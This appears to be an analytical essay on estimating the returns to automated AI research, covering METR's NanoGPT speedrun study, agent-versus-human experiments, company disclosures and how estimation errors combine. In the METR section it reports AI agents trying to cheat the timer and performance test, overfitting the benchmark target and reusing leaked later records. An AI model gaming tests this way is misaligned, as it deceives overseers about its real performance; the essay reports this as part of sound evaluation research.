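If teams of four gain twice as much as researchers working alone, ε is 0.5. In the earlier notation, ε equals λ(1 − κ), where κ is the elasticity of research input with respect to compute. Once research is fully automated on a fixed stock of computers, progress accelerates if ε is larger than β.

The sample size depends on how much luck affects each team. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, provides a rough guide. Two contributors described six improvements that each took about 24 hours and cut training time by 0.3% to 3.1%. At that rate, one person would find about seven improvements in four weeks, and luck alone would make the total vary by about 45%. Differences in ability might raise this to 50%.

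With that much variation, the trial would estimate ε with a standard error of about 0.1. At $150 an hour, the labour would cost about $3.1 million. A company that only wanted to distinguish an ε of 0.5 from 1 would need about nine teams of each size, which would cost $1.1 million.

Estimating β requires teams to start from code of differing efficiency. Half of the teams of each size could start from code that is twice as efficient, and the company could measure how much more slowly they progress. The standard error of β would be about 0.2, which is too large to estimate r precisely. Starting points that differ 33-fold in efficiency, as the first and latest speedrun records do, would reduce it to 0.04. But the later improvements are public, so teams starting from the old code could copy them.

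Four weeks may also be too short. One speedrun contributor needed about 70 hours for a first record, mostly to learn the code and the rules, and 10 minutes for the latest one. Unless participants train beforehand, a trial would partly measure how fast they learn.

A company could reduce the disruption by holding a lottery for spare computing power among projects that its managers rank equally. But an experiment with small increases in compute needs many more teams. With the same variation in progress, estimating the response to compute with a standard error of 0.2 would take about 750 three-month team records if winners got 20% more compute, and about 150 if they got 50% more.

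### METR's NanoGPT study

In July, METR (2026) compared the returns to human and AI effort on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that fixes the hardware and the level of performance the model must reach. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed the two contributors and had a language model estimate the effort behind each record. The contributors had spent 142 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8%. The language model's estimates were lower, so METR scaled them up to match the interviews. By this method, each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500.

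METR then ran six AI models as autonomous agents, each with a budget of up to $10,000 for running the model and its experiments. All six started from the 78th record, which trains in 85.56 seconds. METR calculated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people would achieve the same speed-up as the agent. People outperform the agent only with larger budgets.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR reran their code. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster. The contest's maintainer would have accepted the changes behind roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and rejected others as too closely fitted to the exact target.

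The horizons depend strongly on the assumed cost of human progress.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The contributors reported an average of 24 hours per record, which is probably too low. One contributor also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which adds 28 hours to each of that person's 18 records.

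METR ran each model only once, so part of the difference between models may be luck. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better setup would cost much less but wouldn't produce larger gains. The Decoder notes that the study doesn't cover newer models, including Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

### What the NanoGPT records imply about r

METR found that the human effort needed for a 1% improvement stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Taken literally, this means β is close to zero and r is extremely large. METR doubts that the effort needed would stay constant over a wider range.

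The evidence for a β of zero is weak even over this range. The contributors said that their tools and intuition had improved while good ideas had become scarcer. If these two effects cancelled out, an hour of work had become more effective and β is above zero. The language model may also have underestimated later work by more than earlier work. If true effort per 1% doubled over the period without METR noticing, β would be 1.

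A different calculation from the same data gives a low r. By METR's estimates, cumulative spending on human labour rose from about $50,000 to $250,000 after the 19th record, while training time fell by 57%, making training 2.3 times as fast. If λ is 1 and the idea production function holds from the start, r is ln 2.3 divided by ln 5, or about 0.5. But many early records used techniques developed elsewhere, and neither total includes the cost of that work. Adding $500,000 to each total would raise r to 2.7.

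The contest's outcome is well measured, but its record of inputs is too incomplete to show whether r is above 1. A trial would solve part of this problem by recording hours as people work. Researchers would still have to decide how much earlier research to count, unless they estimated β directly from different starting points.

### Why AI agents are imperfect substitutes for researchers

Experiments with agents are cheap and easy to repeat, but agents may respond differently to extra effort. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. If s is the share of possible improvements within the agent's reach, the share still undiscovered is

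s e^(−ux − vy) + (1 − s) e^(−ux)

where x is spending on people, y is spending on agents, and u and v are the rates at which each finds improvements. People can find all of them, but agents never find those in the second term.

Suppose agents can reach 30% of the improvements and find them ten times as fast as people do for the same money. On a budget with which people find 18% of all improvements, agents find 26%. On twice that budget, people find 33% and agents find 29%. An experiment that doubled the budget would therefore give an elasticity of 0.86 for people and 0.18 for agents. Using the agents' figure for people would make extra researchers look far less useful than they are.

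METR's results fit this pattern, since the agents' gains mostly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. METR also notes that in two earlier benchmarks, RE-Bench and PaperBench, agents did better than people at small budgets but worse at large ones. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that making AI labour cheaper currently does little to speed up research on training efficiency.

An agent's results also depend on the work already done on the problem. Cunningham and Shetty describe an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent tried about 700 changes to another small language model over two days. It kept about 20, which together reduced training time by about 11%. The gains in METR's study may be much smaller partly because people, and some earlier agents, had already thoroughly optimised the NanoGPT code.

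Starting from older code creates another problem, because agents may reuse later improvements from their training data. When METR started agents from the 12th record, Opus 4.7 explicitly applied techniques from later records. METR excluded these runs from its main results. METR also had to keep the timer and the performance test out of the agents' reach after agents tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task.

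Trials with agents are therefore most useful for measuring what current agents add, and researchers would need to repeat them for each new generation. At companies, people and agents mostly work together, which METR didn't test. METR thinks a trial of people with and without AI help would be very informative but hard to organise.

### Testing small-scale findings on larger models

Some improvements from small experiments clearly work at larger scales. Muon, a method for updating a network during training, cut NanoGPT's training time by 21% in October 2024. Developers have since used it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the NanoGPT model.

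Muon is an exceptional success, so it is weak evidence about the typical improvement. A fair test would take a random sample of ideas and train models of several sizes with and without each one. The sample would include some ideas that failed at small scale, because some methods only become valuable with more compute.

If a test used four model sizes, each needing ten times as much compute as the one before, the largest would take 90% of the total compute. Researchers could therefore test many ideas at the three smaller sizes and only a few at the largest. But Ho and Whitfill note that confirming a result at the scale of the leading models takes a training run of that size, which few organisations can afford.

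### Asking managers

The survey Cunningham and colleagues propose costs much less, and its answers are easy to convert into parameters. Suppose a manager expects progress to be 1.2 times as fast with twice the researchers, 1.4 times as fast with twice the compute, and twice as fast with both doubled. The combined effect exceeds the product of the separate effects (1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68), so each input is worth more when the other also grows. In the model Whitfill and Wu use, these answers imply a λ of 1 and an elasticity of substitution of about 0.4, so a shortage of compute would eventually limit progress.

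Small changes in the manager's answers change the estimate a lot. If the manager instead expected progress to be only 1.7 times as fast with both inputs doubled, the elasticity of substitution would be about 0.9. Few people can predict such effects that precisely, especially for changes they have never seen.

Experience with staff surveys also suggests caution. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size and the questions' framing and level of detail, and cited earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

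Even when staff report their productivity accurately, the effect on overall progress can be hard to infer. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take a roughly 40-fold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough. The two estimates imply elasticities of progress with respect to researchers' speed of about 0.19 and 0.43.

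### The company data that would help most

Companies could improve estimates of r without running experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring the speedup requires evidence from inside companies.

The most useful missing figures may be the shares of spending on staff, experimental compute and AI agents, which Cunningham and colleagues use as weights. Suppose staff, experimental compute and algorithmic efficiency all triple in a year, while the use of AI agents grows 100-fold.

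| Agents' average share of research spending | Growth of research input | r |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| 5% | 1.27 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 1.45 | 0.76 |

Without the spending share, outsiders can't tell which row applies.

Another important gap is the training compute of models released since 2024. If outsiders underestimate the latest model's compute by half, and their record covers two years, they overestimate efficiency growth by 0.35 a year. With research input tripling every year, that raises the estimate of r by about 0.3.

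Cunningham and colleagues also ask for efficiency measurements at several scales, which would show how much measured progress depends on growing compute. Companies may already have much of this information, since they test new methods on small models before using them in large ones. Figures for post-training compute would also help, because little is public about how performance improves as that compute increases.

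### What companies disclosed in September 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both published measurements of research automation in September 2026. Anthropic's figures on how much work AI does with only high-level supervision don't measure how much total research input grew or how much algorithms improved.

Besides its figures on agents' working hours and computing use, OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter rose in August to their highest level since records began in January 2025. OpenAI's computing power also grew over the same period, so the rise could reflect more compute, more help from agents, or both.

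The figures are hard to convert into research input. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including project managers, and its measurements cover most but not all use of agents. The disclosure doesn't include how research spending is divided, the training compute of recent models or the growth of algorithmic efficiency. An outsider can therefore see that agents do far more work than before, but can't calculate r.

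### Cost, secrecy and validity

Trials take researchers and computers away from a company's main work. The $3.1 million trial of team size would cost less than 0.5% of OpenAI's estimated salary budget for 2024, but losing 130 skilled people for a month could cost the company much more than their wages. Outside researchers could run the trial instead, but the conditions would be less realistic. A company could also choose a task it needs to work on anyway, so that the improvements offset part of the cost.

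Secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing compute and efficiency figures, because competitors could learn from them. But since r depends only on growth rates, a company could index its efficiency and each research input to 100 in the first year and publish only the indices. It could also give detailed records to an auditor, who would publish its estimate of r and the margin of error. METR has already published an independent assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, covering October 2026.

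Validity is the hardest problem. A contest sets one clear target, but companies also have to decide which targets are worth pursuing. Participants may also find tricks that improve the score without being useful elsewhere, as METR's agents did. Researchers can check for such tricks by testing the improvements on a different model. They can also use several tasks to see whether returns differ. If returns vary widely, an average from small tasks would be a poor guide to frontier research.

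Trials inside a company must also track where resources go. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power it allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% within a week. Increases for other models offset about 85% of the reduction. A trial that measured only the restricted project would greatly overestimate the fall in the company's total research compute.

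### The case for mandatory reporting

Chan and colleagues argue that governments should consider requiring companies to report standard indicators of research automation. Otherwise, most research could become automated without outsiders noticing. They think existing rules either don't adequately cover internal research or don't specify what companies must measure. Voluntary disclosures help, but they are incomplete and differ between companies.

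The proposed reports would go to governments and independent auditors. They would cover the spending split needed to estimate r, the share of research contributions that AI systems produce, and the growth of algorithmic efficiency. They would also describe how companies oversee AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues think the strictest requirements should apply to companies whose systems are the best at AI research or exceed some threshold of ability. They also want public funding for outside measurement.

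Some companies may accept such rules. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic helped write the proposal, and OpenAI supports requiring companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. A common rule would also reduce the disadvantage of being the only company to disclose.

Standard definitions would make figures comparable across companies and years, and make it harder for a company to publish only its most flattering measurements. They wouldn't remove reverse causality, because companies would still choose their own research inputs. Regulators could therefore also ask companies to report the results of any randomised trials, including those that found no effect.

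## How the errors combine in a single estimate

Any estimate of r for language models is exposed to most of these errors at once. Their combined effect depends on the size of each error and on whether the errors have common causes. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, estimate r at ln 3/ln 3, or exactly 1.

### Where the estimate of 1 comes from

The ln 3 in the numerator is the growth of algorithmic efficiency. It comes from the study by Ho and colleagues, which covers only pretraining and ends in 2023.

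The ln 3 underneath is the growth of research input, an average weighted by shares of spending:

g_I = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K

Here L is human researchers, E is experimental compute, K is the computing power that runs AI systems as researchers, and each S is a share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues use ln 3 for the growth rate of L, the top of a range of two- to threefold growth a year. They use the same rate for E because the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. They leave out K, whose share was probably small.

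Because staff and compute both grow at a rate of ln 3, the spending shares don't affect the growth of research input. Rounding the rates also matters little, since research input still roughly triples if staff grows 2.4-fold, compute grows 3.3-fold and a third of spending goes to salaries. The uncertainty is about whether the staff and compute series measure the right things.

### Adding the errors

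Since r is a ratio, it is natural to express each error as a factor by which r could be too high or too low, and to combine the factors as logarithms. For independent errors at the same confidence level, the combined factor f is given by

ln f = √((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)²)

The following factors are illustrative, and each one is meant to cover the true value with 90% probability.

| Source of error | Factor | What it allows for |
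|---|---|---|
| Measure of progress | 2 | Efficiency gains of 1.7-fold to ninefold a year |
| Measure of research input | 1.7 | Input growth of 1.9-fold to 6.5-fold a year |
| Sampling and random variation | 1.7 | About the width of the 90% interval for language models by Ho and Whitfill |

Only the factor for sampling has a published interval behind it. The other two are rough judgements about how much reasonable measures differ.

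The formula gives √(0.69² + 0.53² + 0.53²), or 1.02, which corresponds to a factor of 2.8, so the 90% range for r is about 0.36 to 2.8. Multiplying the three factors would give 5.8, which assumes that every error is at its limit in the same direction.

If ln r is normally distributed, r has a 50% chance of being above 1, a 13% chance of being above 2 and a 13% chance of being below 0.5.

The largest errors dominate the total. Removing all sampling error would reduce the combined factor only from 2.8 to 2.4, while agreeing on the right measure of progress would reduce it to 2.1. Adding two smaller errors, a factor of 1.3 for unsteady growth and another 1.3 for time lags, would raise it only from 2.8 to 3.0.

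### The adjustment for fixed computing power

The compute adjustment can only lower the estimate. With a fixed stock of computers, the strength of the feedback loop is r times an unknown multiplier between 1/3 and 1. The multiplier is 1 if labour can easily replace compute, and 1/3 if it cannot and compute has two-thirds of the weight in research.

| Multiplier for fixed compute | Median strength of the loop | 90% range | Probability of acceleration |
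|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.36 to 2.8 | 50% |
| Anywhere from 1/3 to 1 | 0.58 | 0.18 to 1.8 | 22% |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.93 | 4% |

The middle row treats all values between the limits as equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The probability of acceleration therefore depends more on how well labour can replace compute than on any of the three errors above.

### Errors with a common cause

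The formula for combining errors assumes that they are independent, but some have the same cause. Let c be the correlation between the error in ln g_A and the error in ln g_I. The expression under the square root then gains the term

−2c × ln f₁ × ln f₂

where f₁ and f₂ are the factors for progress and research input. If c is 0.5, the errors partly cancel and the combined factor falls to 2.3. If c is −0.5, they reinforce each other and it rises to 3.3.

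Errors in measuring compute reinforce each other when an analyst uses the same series to calculate efficiency and to measure experimental compute. Suppose the series understates compute growth by 0.2 a year, and the analyst estimates that efficiency and research input both grew by 1.1 a year, so that r appears to be 1. Efficiency really grew by 0.9, because more of the progress came from compute, and research input grew by 1.23 if compute has two-thirds of the weight. The true r is therefore 0.73, but correcting only the efficiency figure would give 0.82.

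Decisions about what to include can have the opposite effect. An analyst who leaves out post-training underestimates the growth of A, but may also leave out the fast-growing teams that work on it. The errors from the two omissions then partly cancel.

### Adjustments based on judgement

Published work seldom combines errors in this way. Cunningham and colleagues give no range for r, but they call their calibration very rough and present other evidence alongside it, including an August 2025 forecasting exercise by METR. Participants estimated the chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters with strong track records.

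Two earlier studies adjust a historical estimate step by step. Forethought raises the estimate twice, by up to about a factor of two each time, which gives a range of roughly 1 to 4. It then lowers the range to roughly 0.5 to 2 because hardware would be constant. Davidson and Houlden start from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and make five adjustments.

| Reason for the adjustment | Multiplier | r afterwards |
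|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency also makes AI more capable | 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 1.45 | 4 |
| Experimental compute stops growing | 0.75 | 3 |
| No new, larger scales of hardware to explore | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The evidence behind these numbers varies. The multiplier of 2 is a compromise between about 1.7 from small machine learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. The 0.56 is the ratio of two measurements of progress in image recognition, which may differ partly by chance. The last adjustment assumes that software can improve about ten-billion-fold before reaching its limits and that r falls steadily to zero on the way. The values for post-training and experimental compute rest mostly on judgement.

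The upward adjustments multiply r by 2.9 and the downward ones divide it by 3.4, so the final value is close to the initial one. That agreement doesn't make the estimate reliable, because changing a single step can change the conclusion. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, uniform on a logarithmic scale, which gives a median of 1.2 and a 58% chance that r is above 1. Replacing their multiplier of 0.75 for experimental compute with the 1/3 suggested by Ho and Whitfill would lower the median to 0.53 and the chance to 21%. Starting from the later estimate of about 1.9 for language models would raise the median to 1.6 and the chance to 71%.

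Davidson and Houlden's range, a factor of 3, is still a reasonable width. If each of the five multipliers could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 and the starting value by a factor of 1.7, independent errors would combine to a factor of 2.9.

Another problem is that the simulation draws r and λ (the parameter for duplicated effort) independently, although r partly depends on λ. Starting from their median values, doubling λ would raise r from 1.2 to 2.4, and each doubling of software would take 78% as long as the one before. If the simulation doubles r without changing λ, the figure is 89%. Drawing the two separately can therefore make the fastest scenarios look slower than they should.

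### A list of biases without sizes

Chan and colleagues list reasons why the true r could differ from published estimates, but they don't attach numbers to them.

| Source of uncertainty | True r compared with estimates |
|---|---|
| Computing power grew alongside research | Lower |
| Most estimates leave out post-training and tools built around models | Higher |
| More capable researchers may achieve what extra copies can't | Higher |
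| Companies may find ways around compute bottlenecks | Higher |
| Authors of papers are an imperfect measure of research labour | Higher or lower |
| Estimates use training efficiency, not inference efficiency | Unclear |
| The equation may fail for very large workforces | Unclear |

The list has more reasons for a higher r than for a lower one, but that is little evidence that the net correction is upward. If growth in computing power means that estimates should be cut to a third, the three upward corrections would have to multiply them by an average of about 1.44 each to offset the cut. The upward corrections also overlap with the downward one, because finding ways around compute bottlenecks would reduce the compute correction.

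Chan and colleagues apply none of these corrections in their 17-month forecast. They report 90% intervals for r, but those intervals don't account for most of the problems on the list.

### Why agreement between estimates is weak evidence

Several central estimates of r lie between about 1 and 2, but this agreement would confirm that the true value is in that region only if the estimates were independent. If five estimates are each uncertain by a factor of 2.8, their average is uncertain by a factor of 1.6 when their errors are independent and 2.4 when the errors have a correlation of 0.7. With that correlation, adding more estimates of the same kind could not bring the factor below 2.35.

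The correlation is unknown, but the estimates have a lot in common. If the computer vision result of Erdil and colleagues is too high because it leaves out growing compute, then Forethought's estimate and Davidson and Houlden's both start from a number that is too high. Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill, who used the same Bayesian method as Erdil and colleagues. Nearly all of these studies use the idea production function and would be wrong if it doesn't describe AI research.

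Many of the same people also worked on these estimates. Anson Ho contributed to the computer vision estimate and to the later one with Parker Whitfill, who also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Tom Davidson co-wrote the Forethought report, the study with Houlden, and the paper by Chan and colleagues. This is normal in a small field, and the authors don't all reach the same conclusions. But people who know the earlier results may look harder for mistakes when a new estimate is far from those results.

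A paper can also repeat another paper's conclusion without adding evidence. Chan and colleagues write, citing Cunningham and colleagues, that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, so their claim depends on the same assumption that r is 1.

### What the range means for a decision

The 15% threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculate for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index assumes an r of 1. For other values, the required gain in research productivity per point is

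1/(6.5 × r)

| r | Required gain in research productivity per point |
|---|---|
| 0.36 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 7.7% |
| 2.8 | 5.5% |

The gain calculated from Anthropic's staff survey is about 9% per point. This is far below the threshold if r is 0.5 and above it if r is 2. The gain meets the threshold if r is about 1.8 or higher, which has a probability of about 18% under the illustrative errors. The compute adjustment should not be applied to r here, because a shortage of compute already lowers the gain in research productivity.

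The 9% is probably too high, because it takes the engineers' reported fourfold gain at face value. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4% per point, and r would have to be at least 3.6. Human labour is also only one input to research. If its weight is one third, even a fourfold gain in labour productivity adds only about 3% per point to research productivity, and r would have to exceed 5.

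However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the latest eight points, the gain per point would be about 17 to 19%, enough to cross the threshold even with an r of 1.

Whether a government should prepare for acceleration also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. With an 18% probability that the threshold has been crossed, preparing is worthwhile if failing to prepare for a real acceleration would do more than about 4.6 times as much harm as preparing unnecessarily. If the true productivity gain is twofold, the probability falls to 2% and the harm would have to be almost 50 times as great. Better data on how much each new model helps researchers could therefore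 change the decision even if the estimate of r became no more precise.
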